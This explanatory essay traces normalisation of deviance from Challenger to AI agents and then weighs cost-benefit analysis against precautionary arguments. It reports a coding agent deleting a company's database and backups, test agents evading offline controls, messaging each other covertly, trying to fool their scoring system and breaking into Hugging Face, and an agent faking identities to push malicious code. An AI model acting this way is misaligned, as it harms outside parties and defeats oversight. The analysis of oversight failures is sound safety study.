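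### Diane Vaughan's five steps

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years on the *Challenger* documents, and in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she named the process normalisation of deviance. An organisation comes to treat a warning sign as acceptable, one review at a time. She found the same sequence again and again in the history of the booster joints:

1. Engineers find a sign of possible danger, such as an eroded ring.
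2. Officials formally acknowledge that the risk has gone up.
3. Engineers study the evidence and find a reason to think the risk tolerable, such as the supposed safety factor of three or the backup ring.
4. Officials formally accept the risk, so damage of that size now counts as expected.
5. The shuttle flies and comes back.

The safe return then serves as evidence in the next review. When reviewers see somewhat worse damage, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed none, so each step looks small and reasonable to them.

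Feynman saw standards slip in the same way for the main engines, where the turbine blades were cracking. American aviation regulators count a cracked blade as a failure, and they approve an engine for a given running time only if two samples have run twice as long without failing. NASA began with a similar rule but later limited the blades to 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which inspectors had first seen cracks. Nobody had checked those blades between 1,100 and 1,375 seconds, so the cracks could have started well before the limit. About two thirds of the blade sets that ran past the limit had cracks. Some officials then proposed counting only a broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

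Vaughan had expected to find misconduct, but she found that most of the apparent rule-breaking consisted of waivers that NASA's procedures allowed. In 1985, for example, after a ring in a different type of joint had failed, NASA put a formal constraint on further launches, and the manager of the booster programme waived it for every flight that followed, as he was entitled to do. Vaughan also found that managers believed the joint was an acceptable risk because it had been accepted in a long series of reviews. She did not find that they had weighed the crew's lives against the schedule and gambled. On the night before the launch, they applied their usual standard, which required quantitative evidence, to engineers whose worry was well founded but who did not have enough data to meet it.

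If Vaughan is right, the managers underestimated the risk, and a rule against reckless gambling would not have stopped them. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, never accepted so mild a judgment of them, and the remark about the management hat does sound like someone choosing to set a worry aside. Feynman also suspected that NASA exaggerated the shuttle's reliability, either to outsiders or to itself. Vaughan's account fits the reviews of 1984 and 1985 very well. It is less convincing about Thiokol's managers on the final evening, who had a customer to please and had just heard their own engineers advise against launching. Whatever the managers believed, it was the crew who died, and they had not been told about the seals.

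### AI agents and the missing disaster

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents. He warns that developers and their customers treat the output of language models as reliable when it is not, especially when an attacker can influence what the model reads. In a prompt injection, for instance, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for an AI agent to carry out. According to Simon Willison's summary in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), Rehberger argues that most runs go well, so companies gradually drop human checks, and that they mistake a lack of successful attacks for good security.

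In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (2026), Willison, a software developer who writes widely on AI, forecast a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. Many people, himself included, let these agents do almost anything on their computers, and they feel a little safer each time nothing is wiped. He repeated the warning on a Lenny's Newsletter podcast published in April. He also admitted that he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months and that it has not happened yet.

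His poor record as a forecaster is weak evidence about the risk. If such an attack had a 15% chance of happening in any half-year, there would still be a 38% chance of three years without one. A person who predicts disaster every six months will eventually be right whatever the odds, so an attack would not prove much about his judgement either.

Willison's account of his own habits is better evidence. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), he writes that he no longer reviews every line of code his agents produce, even for software that other people depend on. He sees an element of normalisation of deviance in this and feels guilty about it. He had been warning others about the pattern for months, but that did not prevent it in his own work.

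Willison may also have had good reason to check the agents' code less, since they had become more reliable and it is sensible to check a reliable worker less. He would be repeating the shuttle managers' mistake if he relied only on a run of good results, without understanding how the agents fail. He seems to rely on some of both. He knows which simple tasks the agents get right, but he also compares them with a colleague's team whose code he would not read line by line, and concedes that, unlike an agent, a team has a reputation to lose.

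### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups on 24 April 2026. The agent, the editor Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test copy of the system. When it ran into a problem, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Jer Crane, the founder, said the deletion took nine seconds. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent's later explanation was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy and had not read the provider's documentation.

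The deletion was a common-cause failure, since one command destroyed both the data and the backups. It fits Vaughan's sequence less well. Crane also blames Cursor for advertising safeguards against destructive actions, though he blames Railway most. Trusting a safeguard that then fails is different from accepting a known fault. Calling the deletion normalisation of deviance would require evidence that the agent had overstepped before and that someone had let it pass.

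### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, could solve security puzzles. It had switched off many of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to measure what the models could do at full strength. The models got around the controls that were supposed to keep them offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

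OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, which was not allowed, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed the gaps they found, rebuilt the service and let testing resume. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the May sightings or grasp what they meant. Within days the agents were online again, and the worst of the break-in took place between 11 and 13 July.

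The repair and restart in July look like a fast version of Vaughan's steps, with a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement, a review and a return to service. But NASA's managers knew about the erosion and approved it in writing, while OpenAI's leaders approved a restart without knowing what they were restarting. Vaughan's concept of "structural secrecy", in which organisations keep information from the people who need it without anyone meaning to hide it, applies more directly here than those steps.

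OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents, and it said so publicly on 21 July. Its system for monitoring models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got in.

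OpenAI describes the agents mainly as looking for the answers to their puzzles, but METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were trying to learn how to fool the scoring system. The two organisations identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. *AIs as Modern Genies*, by the security writers Schneier and Raghavan, places this incident and the PocketOS deletion in a wider class of cases in which a system completes its task in a way its owners never wanted, because no one can list every restriction in advance. On that view, the problem is less that people ignored a warning than that they could not have described the danger beforehand.

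### Whether anyone behaved differently afterwards

OpenAI paused a type of training for its newest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it published its account on 26 August. It made monitoring compulsory for tests of its stronger models that use tools, and set rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Staff who receive the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the changes have taken time and money. They also address the weakness exposed in July, because there would now be somewhere to report the May sightings.

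Other organisations were slower to respond, though they had little time. Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a test, run from 25 to 28 July, that gave agents open access to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing.

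By AISI's account, this was close to a textbook case of normalisation. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The shuttle's reviewers similarly relied on an earlier acceptance of risk when the day was colder. AISI says staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

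In early August, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models had reached outside systems. Willison notes that one outside testing firm, Irregular, was involved in incidents at all three, and that its test environments had been connected to the internet by mistake. One supplier's error can therefore undermine the precautions of several laboratories.

All these changes concern testing inside laboratories, where the safeguards had been deliberately turned off. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test fell more than a hundredfold with the settings that ChatGPT customers get. An ordinary buyer could reasonably conclude that what happened in July had little to do with them, but also that their protection depends on settings that someone may one day switch off.

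### How careful are the people who adopt AI?

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts slow adoption where mistakes are costly. Hospitals, banks and power companies have regulators, lawyers and old procedures, and they want evidence before they change. One example is a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in a real hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions learn to go slowly from experiences like this.

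Writers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in 2025 that the least cautious adopters, rather than careful institutions, set the pace of adoption. Individual doctors, lawyers and officials consult chatbots without waiting for their employers' approval, and a firm that holds back may lose business to one that does not. The history of the sepsis tool partly supports this view, since hundreds of American hospitals had installed it before outside researchers published their test of it in 2021.

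The two sides can both be right about the people they describe. Suppose 1,000 firms each estimate the daily failure rate of the $100 tool, and the true rate is twice the break-even rate. Suppose also that the median estimate is correct and about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of three of the truth. Roughly 260 firms will then put the rate below break-even and buy the tool, and all 260 will lose money on average. Even if the typical firm believes the tool fails twice as often as it does, about 100 firms will still buy it. As with IT budgets, this requires no general bias, because the firms that buy are the ones that underestimated the failure rate. Competition makes this worse if these firms' early savings, which are real, persuade others to buy the tool too.

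Narayanan and Kapoor say that rules and liability discourage people from accepting warning signs, but such measures work best on risks that someone has already seen. Schneier and Raghavan observe that laws, unions, courts and public opinion did eventually shape earlier technologies, usually after a good deal of preventable damage. Even buyers who consider themselves careful may be relying on thin evidence. Willison says a large company should want at least two other giant firms to have used a new system successfully for six months before buying it. That is sensible protection against a system that fails every week, but two firms using it for six months each adds up to only one year of use, which is very little evidence about rare failures.

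In a joint article in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI systems must not control critical systems, but they still disagree about whether people will let them. The incidents of 2026 do not settle that disagreement. They happened in software, where adoption is fastest, and in tests, not in hospitals or power stations, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But OpenAI and AISI employ some of the people who know most about how AI agents fail, and they still relaxed or forgot a check.

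### Learning from disasters alone

Investigators study *Challenger* because it exploded, which limits what they can conclude from it. Imagine 1,000 factories, where managers at 900 of them ignore a known warning sign. Suppose that ignoring the sign does not affect the risk of disaster, and that 1% of all factories have one. There would be about ten disasters, and about nine of the ten inquiries would find that managers had ignored a warning. No one would investigate the other 891 factories where managers ignored a warning.

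Hindsight adds to the problem. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people judged the reported ending much more likely than people who hadn't been told, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. An investigator who knows which joint failed is likely to read memos about that joint as warnings and skip the memos about the hundreds of parts that held. OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ on this point. The company wrote in its technical report that some early signals *could* have triggered an earlier response, and in its public summary that they *should* have.

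The shuttle is better evidence than most cases because it offers some of the comparisons they lack. Records of O-ring damage cover both cold and warm flights, and the Thiokol engineers objected before *Challenger* launched. Feynman also reported that NASA had loosened its rules for the main engines much as it had for the boosters, yet the engines never destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights. This doesn't show that the looser rules were good enough, though they may have been. Feynman guessed that the engines had at least a 1 in 500 chance of ending a mission, and at 1 in 500 there is a 76% chance of 135 flights without a loss. Foam loss also allows a comparison, since foam fell on at least 65 flights and destroyed only *Columbia*.

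AISI's count of 10 runs in 122 is useful for the same reason, although all the runs came from one evaluation and most of the trouble came from a single agent. METR has asked AI companies to go further by logging such incidents systematically and letting independent researchers investigate or review the most serious, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A log kept from the start would include the warnings that came to nothing. To show how often accepting a warning leads to harm, it would also have to record the runs in which agents overstepped, staff noticed, and testing continued.

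## A careful cost-benefit case compared with general appeals to risk

NASA's reviewers compared each eroded O-ring with the damage they had already accepted, so no single flight seemed to call for a halt. People who propose a risky technology can guard against this gradual acceptance by writing down in advance what could go wrong, how they know, and which result would change their minds. Public arguments about technology are seldom this specific, with one side saying that the technology could cause a catastrophe and the other replying that it hasn't caused one yet.

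### Kaplan and Garrick's three questions

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines a risk as the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each way of failing gets one line in a list, with its probability and its damage, and the whole list is the risk. The list for the $100 tool so far has one line, a failure that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each day and would do $2 million in damage.

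Kaplan and Garrick object to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence. A 1 in 10 chance each day of losing $2,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of losing $2 million both cost $200 a day on average, but the first is a routine expense and the second could close a small firm. They propose a curve showing, for every size of loss, the chance of losing at least that much. An analyst who is unsure of the chances would draw several curves, such as one that the true frequencies are 90% likely to lie below. This partly answers the complaint by Lewis's review group that the *Reactor Safety Study* understated its uncertainty.

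Other critics of that study said that no list of accidents is ever complete, and that they worried most about the accidents nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this and add a last category to the list, called "other". They argue that there is always one piece of evidence about this category, which is that no accident in it has happened yet. If one had, it would have its own line on the list. Suppose an unlisted failure of the tool would cost $10 million. If such failures happened once in 100,000 days, they would cost $100 a day on average, as much as the tool saves. By the rule of three, it would take 300,000 days without an unlisted failure to show that they are rarer than that.

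This method estimates how often unlisted failures happen but not how large they might be, which matters more when losses are fat-tailed.

Kaplan and Garrick think "what is an acceptable risk?" is the wrong question, because people should accept a risk only for the benefits that come with it. Even then, the risk is unacceptable if another option brings the same benefit more safely, or if a small expense would reduce it.

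### What a careful case contains

A buyer needs to know a few things that the three questions don't cover. The table lists them for the $100 tool, assuming that 240 firms pooled a year of records and found six failures, the expected number.

| What the buyer states | For the $100 tool |
|---|---|
| The alternative and its own risks | Carrying on without the tool, which costs $100 a day more and may have failures of its own |
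| The ways of failing | The known $2 million failure, and a line for failures nobody has listed |
| A range for each probability, with its source | 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 4,600 a day, best estimate 1 in 10,000, from six failures in 60,000 days |
| The size of the worst loss | $2 million each time so far, with no proven ceiling |
| Who bears it | The firm up to $500,000, and its customers above that |
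| Whether anyone can undo it | The firm can stop using the tool, but it can't recover what a failure destroys |
| What waiting or a trial would teach | Almost nothing from one firm's clean year, and a good deal from pooled records |
| What result would change the decision | A failure rate above break-even for the version the firm buys |

The source of a probability estimate matters as much as its range. A figure of 1 in 10,000 could come from six recorded failures or from a salesperson, and the buyer can judge how wrong it might be only in the first case. Here the range includes the tool's break-even probability, with the tool earning about $26 a day at the favourable end and losing about $335 a day at the other. The range is too narrow if the firms' failures are not independent.

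The first row alone can change the answer. If the old method has a 1 in 20,000 daily chance of the same $2 million loss, that risk costs $100 a day on average, and the firm does equally well with or without the tool.

### Paying to make the tool safer

The tool on its own loses $100 a day on average. Suppose that for $20 a day the firm can add a safeguard that cuts the chance of failure tenfold, to 1 in 100,000. The daily result is then

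$100 − $20 − (1/100,000 × $2,000,000) = $100 − $20 − $20 = $60.

Alternatively, the firm can leave the chance of failure alone and keep backups that limit the damage to $50,000:

$100 − (1/10,000 × $50,000) = $100 − $5 = $95, before the cost of the backups.

Backups are worth buying at any price below $95 a day if they are the only protection available, but only below $35 if the firm could buy the safeguard instead, because the safeguard would save a net $60 a day. Buying both makes little sense because the safeguard would cost $20 a day and save only $4.50 once the backups are in place.

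Suppose the backups cost $25 a day. The best choice then depends on how often the unprotected tool fails.

| Daily chance of failure | Tool alone | With the safeguard | With the backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | +$90 | +$79 | +$75 |
| 1 in 50,000 | +$60 | +$76 | +$74 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −$100 | +$60 | +$70 |
| 1 in 2,000 | −$900 | −$20 | +$50 |
| 1 in 500 | −$3,900 | −$320 | −$25 |

The tool alone is best if it fails less than once in 90,000 days. The safeguard is best if the rate is between one failure in 90,000 days and one in 30,000, and the backups are best from there to about one in 670. If the tool fails more often than that, the firm should not use it at all. The whole range from the pooled records falls where the backups are best, so the firm does not need to settle whether the true rate is one in 8,000 days or one in 12,000.

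The other assumptions have break-even points too. The safeguard must cut failures by a factor of at least 2.5, or the firm would do better without the tool, and a supplier's promise of a tenfold cut is weak evidence that it will. The backups must also survive the failure, which those at PocketOS did not. If one failure in 20 destroyed the backups and cost the full $2 million, the firm would still earn about $60 a day. It would lose money if more than about a third of failures destroyed them at that cost.

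These sums include everyone's losses, but a firm that bears little of the loss may refuse the safeguard, just as a firm with few assets won't pay for monitoring. If contracts capped the firm's liability at $100,000, it would earn $90 a day from the unprotected tool and only $79 with the safeguard. A cost-benefit case that leaves out who bears the loss can therefore lead to the wrong recommendation even when all its figures are correct.

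### What a firm can gain by waiting

An ordinary cost-benefit calculation compares buying with not buying. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a third option, waiting, is often worth more than either. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The owner knows what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, since it might contain valuable genetic material. The owner can keep the forest now and clear it later, but can't get it back after clearing it.

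The tool can pose the same problem. Suppose a firm thinks there is an 80% chance that the tool fails one day in 100,000, which would earn $80 a day, and a 20% chance that it fails one day in 5,000, which would lose $300 a day. The average is a gain of $4 a day, so a ten-year contract with no way out is worth $10,000. If the firm waits a year and finds out which kind of tool it is, it can sign for the other nine years only if the tool is good:

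80% × $80 × 2,250 days = $144,000.

Waiting therefore adds $134,000, a gain economists call the quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, because the firm is still choosing the option with the highest average payoff.

Waiting makes sense only if the firm learns something during the year. Otherwise it just forgoes $1,000. Watching one neighbour use the tool safely for a year would raise the probability that the tool is good from 80% to only 81%. Watching 240 firms for a year would nearly settle the question, since they should have about 12 failures if the tool is bad and fewer than one if it is good.

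If every firm waits for the others, though, nobody learns how safe the technology is. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone goes ahead. That assumption fits a forest that botanists are studying anyway, but much of the information about a new technology comes only from using it, so a limited trial may be better than waiting. A short trial will almost never include a failure that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each day, but staff can deliberately cause faults to test the backups, and they can count small faults. If the technology has 100 small faults for every disaster, a 250-day trial should show two or three of them. Feynman made a similar point about the space shuttle's near failures.

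Delay can also cause harm. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where waiting avoids irrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. There is little evidence on how much quasi-option value matters in practice. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but getting the forest's ordinary values right mattered considerably more.

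### What governments ask of their own analysts

American agencies weigh the costs and benefits of regulations under Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, analysts who can't measure an important effect should do a break-even calculation, working out how large the effect would have to be to change the answer. The White House budget office issued a revised version in 2023 but, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025), withdrew it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text. Cordes (2026), one of eight invited reviewers of the 2023 draft, thinks research had advanced enough by then to justify a substantial update.

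The 1993 American order that a regulation's benefits must justify its costs also remains in force. But Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, say that newer orders have largely displaced it. Agencies must now repeal ten rules for each new one and save at least as much as the new rule costs. Under that test, a rule requiring the $20 safeguard would count as a cost of $20 a day, and the $180 a day of losses it prevents would not count.

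Britain's equivalent is HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which replaced all earlier editions in February 2026. Under this guidance, officials should assess the costs, benefits and risks of several options. In its *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, the Treasury concedes that decision-makers had relied too much on benefit-cost ratios, and promises to clarify that it endorses no fixed threshold for them.

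HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* includes a 1% catastrophic risk in the rate at which it discounts future benefits, to allow for the chance that a disaster wipes out a project's returns before anyone enjoys them. This is the only figure for catastrophe in the British guidance, and it does not measure the damage the project itself might do, since the same 1% applies to a school and a reactor.

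### "It could be catastrophic" and "we cannot rule it out"

Both statements are true of the $100 tool. They would also be true if it failed one day in 10 million and cost 20 cents a day on average, so they can't help a buyer decide which tool to refuse.

General appeals to risk also leave out the risks of the alternative. Sunstein makes this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A rule against any step that might cause serious harm would forbid both nuclear reactors and the coal plants that might replace them. It would stop regulators from approving a drug that might injure patients and from delaying one that might save them. Taken literally, the rule forbids every choice, including doing nothing. Sunstein thinks it seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, as many did when they drove instead of flying after September 2001. Kaplan and Garrick had already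 given critics of reactors much the same reply, that whatever a country builds instead could also fail in ways no one has listed.

The reply is sound, but Kaplan and Garrick go too far when they say that failures missing from the list can't be a reason to prefer one option over another, because an old method may have a much longer record. If 240 firms have used it for 40 years without a surprise, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 800,000 days for unlisted failures. One year with the new tool gives a limit of 1 in 20,000. A buyer can reasonably worry more about surprises from the new tool, but only while its record is short. Sunstein himself favours some extra caution where the worst outcome is catastrophic.

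People who say "we cannot rule it out" often treat some number, such as 1%, as the minimum probability of any disaster they can imagine. Brian Chau argues against this in From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay aimed at people who give AI a small chance of destroying humanity. He argues that past disasters don't imply a 1% or 5% chance of one many times larger. In large systems, probabilities are often close to zero or one. For example, the chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. He adds that past scientific and industrial revolutions all slowed down before producing anything like superintelligence.

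Chau is right that a minimum probability of disaster needs justification. If each of 500 inventions had a 1% chance of causing some unprecedented disaster, we should expect about five such disasters, and anyone who proposes the 1% should be able to point to them. But adding coins keeps making a run of all heads less likely only if the flips are independent. If there is one chance in 1,000 that somebody has swapped in two-headed coins, the chance of 40 heads is about one in 1,000, and adding more coins barely changes it. Likewise, two safeguards are more likely to fail together if their failures share a cause. And if a large system is almost certainly safe on one side of a threshold and almost certain to fail on the other, a person who is 99% sure it is on the safe side should put the chance of failure at about 1%.

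Chau considers the objection that one's own reasoning might be wrong, and answers that well-tested patterns deserve trust until someone produces evidence against them. That is reasonable for coins, but harder to accept for a technology that differs from earlier ones in the way that worries people. A better practice, suggested by a reader's response to the essay, is to list particular disasters, ask whether there is a good argument for each, and add up the chances. Kaplan and Garrick's list requires the same thing.

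### "Nothing has gone wrong so far" and "past warnings were wrong"

People on the other side point to a clean record, but the rule of three shows how little this proves about a rare failure. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why people find a clean record so persuasive. His first example is a security guard who stops checking noises because they have always been the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would be just as accurate.

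Another example shows how an institution can come to prefer the rock. A volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, and a queen appoints experts to watch it. Some study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm. Others secretly always say the volcano isn't erupting. Over a 40-year career, an expert who always says no has a 96% chance of never being wrong. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes confident experts until none of those left study the lava.

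Alexander worries most about false confidence. Someone who starts out 99.9% sure and then hears several experts agree may become 99.999% sure, which cuts their estimate of the risk a hundredfold. If the experts all relied on the same rule of thumb, their agreement adds no evidence. People can gain false confidence in the same way from years without a failure at firms that run the same software.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the rock in *Rock is Strong*, and doubts that a real guard would ignore the sound of breaking glass. Alexander also describes a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin and misses two or three cancers in a career. Mowshowitz estimates that she sees 160,000 patients and that more careful examination would have saved two. At $100 for each extra examination, that comes to $8 million for each life saved, before counting the harm from false alarms and needless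 treatment. His argument is good, and it supports doing the calculation, because a simple rule is sensible when checking costs more than the losses it prevents, and that varies from case to case.

A series of false alarms does not show that the next one will be false too, though people often conclude that it does. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024) illustrates this with a patient who tries an untested drug. The doctor warns against 100 mg, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and each time the patient takes the dose and is fine. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Each warning was sensible, because nobody knew which dose was dangerous and each increase brought the patient closer to it.

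Alexander works out how much a false alarm should count against the person who raised it. Suppose one theory gives a 2% chance of disaster at each step, a rival theory gives none, and we initially consider them equally likely. After three safe steps, the first theory still has a 48.5% chance of being right. The same reasoning applies to the $100 tool. If a critic says it fails one day in 10,000, its supplier says one in 100,000, and a firm initially finds both claims equally likely, ten years without a failure should lower its trust in the critic only from 50% to 44%.

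A critic who had said the tool had a 50% chance of failing each year should have lost nearly all credibility by then. We should lose trust quickly in people who confidently predicted disaster and slowly in those who gave it a small chance. Alexander makes this distinction himself, and it is the most useful part of the essay.

His drug example also depends on each step being more dangerous than the last, which is true of doses and, he thinks, of AI models as they become more powerful. Opponents of a California bill to require safety tests for the largest models had pointed out that earlier fears about smaller ones had not come true. Other technologies may become less dangerous over time as their makers fix faults. The dispute is then really about whether the risk is rising or falling, and the number of past false alarms is a poor guide to that.

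### "It is uncertain, so go ahead"

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a technology as large as AI, just as nobody foresaw those of fire or the printing press. He thought that people who reason their way into fearing AI have fallen for "an illusion of predictability". He also said that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways things hold together, so people grow gloomier the longer they discuss AI. He concluded that we should go ahead with it.

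Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* is Alexander's reply. If we have no idea what will happen, he says, it doesn't follow that all will be well. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth, and tries three ways of making Cowen's argument work:

- Disasters that kill everyone are very rare, so we should assume this won't be one. But nobody has seen such a ship before. One person may compare AI with a hundred inventions that did not wipe us out, and another with the earlier human species that more intelligent successors replaced.
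- There are a hundred things that might happen, and destruction is only one of them. But anyone can shrink a risk this way by inventing more harmless endings.
- There is no proof of danger. But early in 2020 there was also no proof that the new coronavirus spread between people.

His own advice is weaker. He says a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. His second objection applies to this too, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, a firm that knows nothing about the tool can't give a 50% chance to a failure tomorrow.

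A better reply to Cowen is that a firm unsure of a probability can still average the possible values. Suppose a firm thinks the tool is equally likely to fail one day in 100,000 or one day in 5,000. A manager might settle on something in between, such as 1 in 22,000, and expect to gain about $10 a day. But the average of the two rates is about 1 in 9,500, which gives an expected loss of $110 a day. The higher failure rate makes up most of that average, so averaging makes the tool look worse than the middle figure does.

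Cowen's comparison with fire still has some force. Most large inventions have done more good than harm, and a society that had demanded a full analysis of each would have lost a great deal. That history supports going ahead when a failure would be small and people could learn from it, but it offers only weak support when people might not recover from the first failure.

### What general appeals are good for

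A buyer who has done no analysis has to decide whether to pay for one, and may have only the general claim that "it could be catastrophic" to guide the decision. For a tool that might lose $25,000 a year, a $5,000 study is worth buying if it has better than a 1 in 5 chance of preventing a year's use. Few people would object to a general appeal to risk that led only to a study.

General appeals to risk can also shift the burden of proof to those who want to proceed. On the evening before *Challenger* flew, the people urging delay had to make the careful case, but the burden should have been on those who wanted to launch in colder weather than for any previous flight. When a pause forgoes little and the possible loss is huge, a warning doesn't need much support. Stopping the $100-a-day tool for a day forgoes $100, so if a pause would prevent a $2 million failure, it is justified when the warning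 has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being right.

The same reasoning limits how long the pause should last. A firm that pauses every day because of the same vague warning has effectively stopped using the tool. After the first few days, it should ask the person who raised the alarm what evidence would resolve the concern. The Thiokol engineers could have answered that, since they gave a specific temperature in their advice.

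### When a number hides ignorance

Critics of cost-benefit analysis object that a precise figure can hide how little anyone knows. Aven (2010) notes that in a one-off situation, the probabilities in Kaplan and Garrick's list are subjective, meaning they express somebody's degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick accept this, but argue that people with no data have nothing else to work with. They also claim that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same figures. This helps little in practice, because two people almost never have the same evidence or read it the same way. At NASA, the lowest estimate of the shuttle's risk had the least support.

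Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the ignorance, however. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, contrasts calculated risks with assessments whose conclusion is an adjective, such as "small". Everyone at NASA could have agreed that the risk to the shuttle was small, and their disagreement became visible only when Feynman asked for figures.

Leaving out the numbers on one side of a cost-benefit comparison can mislead even more. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency issued limits on emissions from gas turbines and, for the first time in about 30 years of such rules, put no money value on the health benefits, saying the estimates were too uncertain. Fraas and colleagues point out that its analysis still gives figures for what the rule costs and saves businesses. The deaths and hospital visits that a stricter rule would have prevented appear only in words, so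 readers who compare the totals will in effect count them as zero.

A range would have been more honest. The buyer of the $100 tool doesn't know exactly how often it fails, but can say that the rate is probably between 1 in 27,000 and 1 in 4,600, that this estimate is based on six failures, and that backups pay for themselves anywhere in that range. If a range is so wide that no affordable protection works across all of it, the case for the tool rests on a guess.

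## Losses that cannot be recovered: ruin and the precautionary principle

Expected value is a good guide for a firm that can absorb a failure, because its gains and losses average out over the years. Ruin is a loss after which the decision-maker cannot continue, such as a firm's bankruptcy or a species' extinction, so later gains cannot make up for it. When ruin is possible, a choice can have an excellent average result and still end badly for almost everyone who makes it.

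### A favourable bet that leaves most gamblers broke

In Astral Codex Ten's *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023), Scott Alexander imagines a gambler with $1,000 who can bet on one coin flip a day. A correct guess doubles the stake and a wrong one loses it. The gambler is slightly psychic and guesses right 75% of the time, so each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average.

A gambler who stakes everything five times in a row ends up with an average of

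$1,000 × 1.5^5 ≈ $7,594.

Suppose two gamblers each start with $1,000 and make even-money bets on a coin that gives them a 75% chance of winning each flip. The cautious gambler stakes $1 each time and has an average of only $1,002.50 after five flips. The bold gambler stakes everything each time, so he has to win all five flips to keep anything. The chance of that is 0.75^5, or about 24%, and he goes broke the other 76% of the time. After 40 flips, the bold gambler's average has grown to about $11 billion, all of which comes from a 1 in 100,000 chance of holding $1.1 quadrillion.

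If 1,000 gamblers each staked everything on a single flip with a 75% chance of winning and shared the proceeds, about 750 would win, so the average outcome would be a sensible guide for the group. It is a poor guide for one gambler who stakes everything on each flip in sequence, because the first loss leaves nothing to bet.

### How much to stake

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, imagined a gambler who hears baseball results early over a private wire that sometimes introduces errors. Kelly noted that betting everything each time gives the highest average winnings, but anyone who kept doing it would certainly go broke.

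Suppose the gambler instead stakes the same fraction *f* of the money each time. A win multiplies the money by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over a long run, about three quarters of the flips will be wins, so the money typically grows per flip by a factor of

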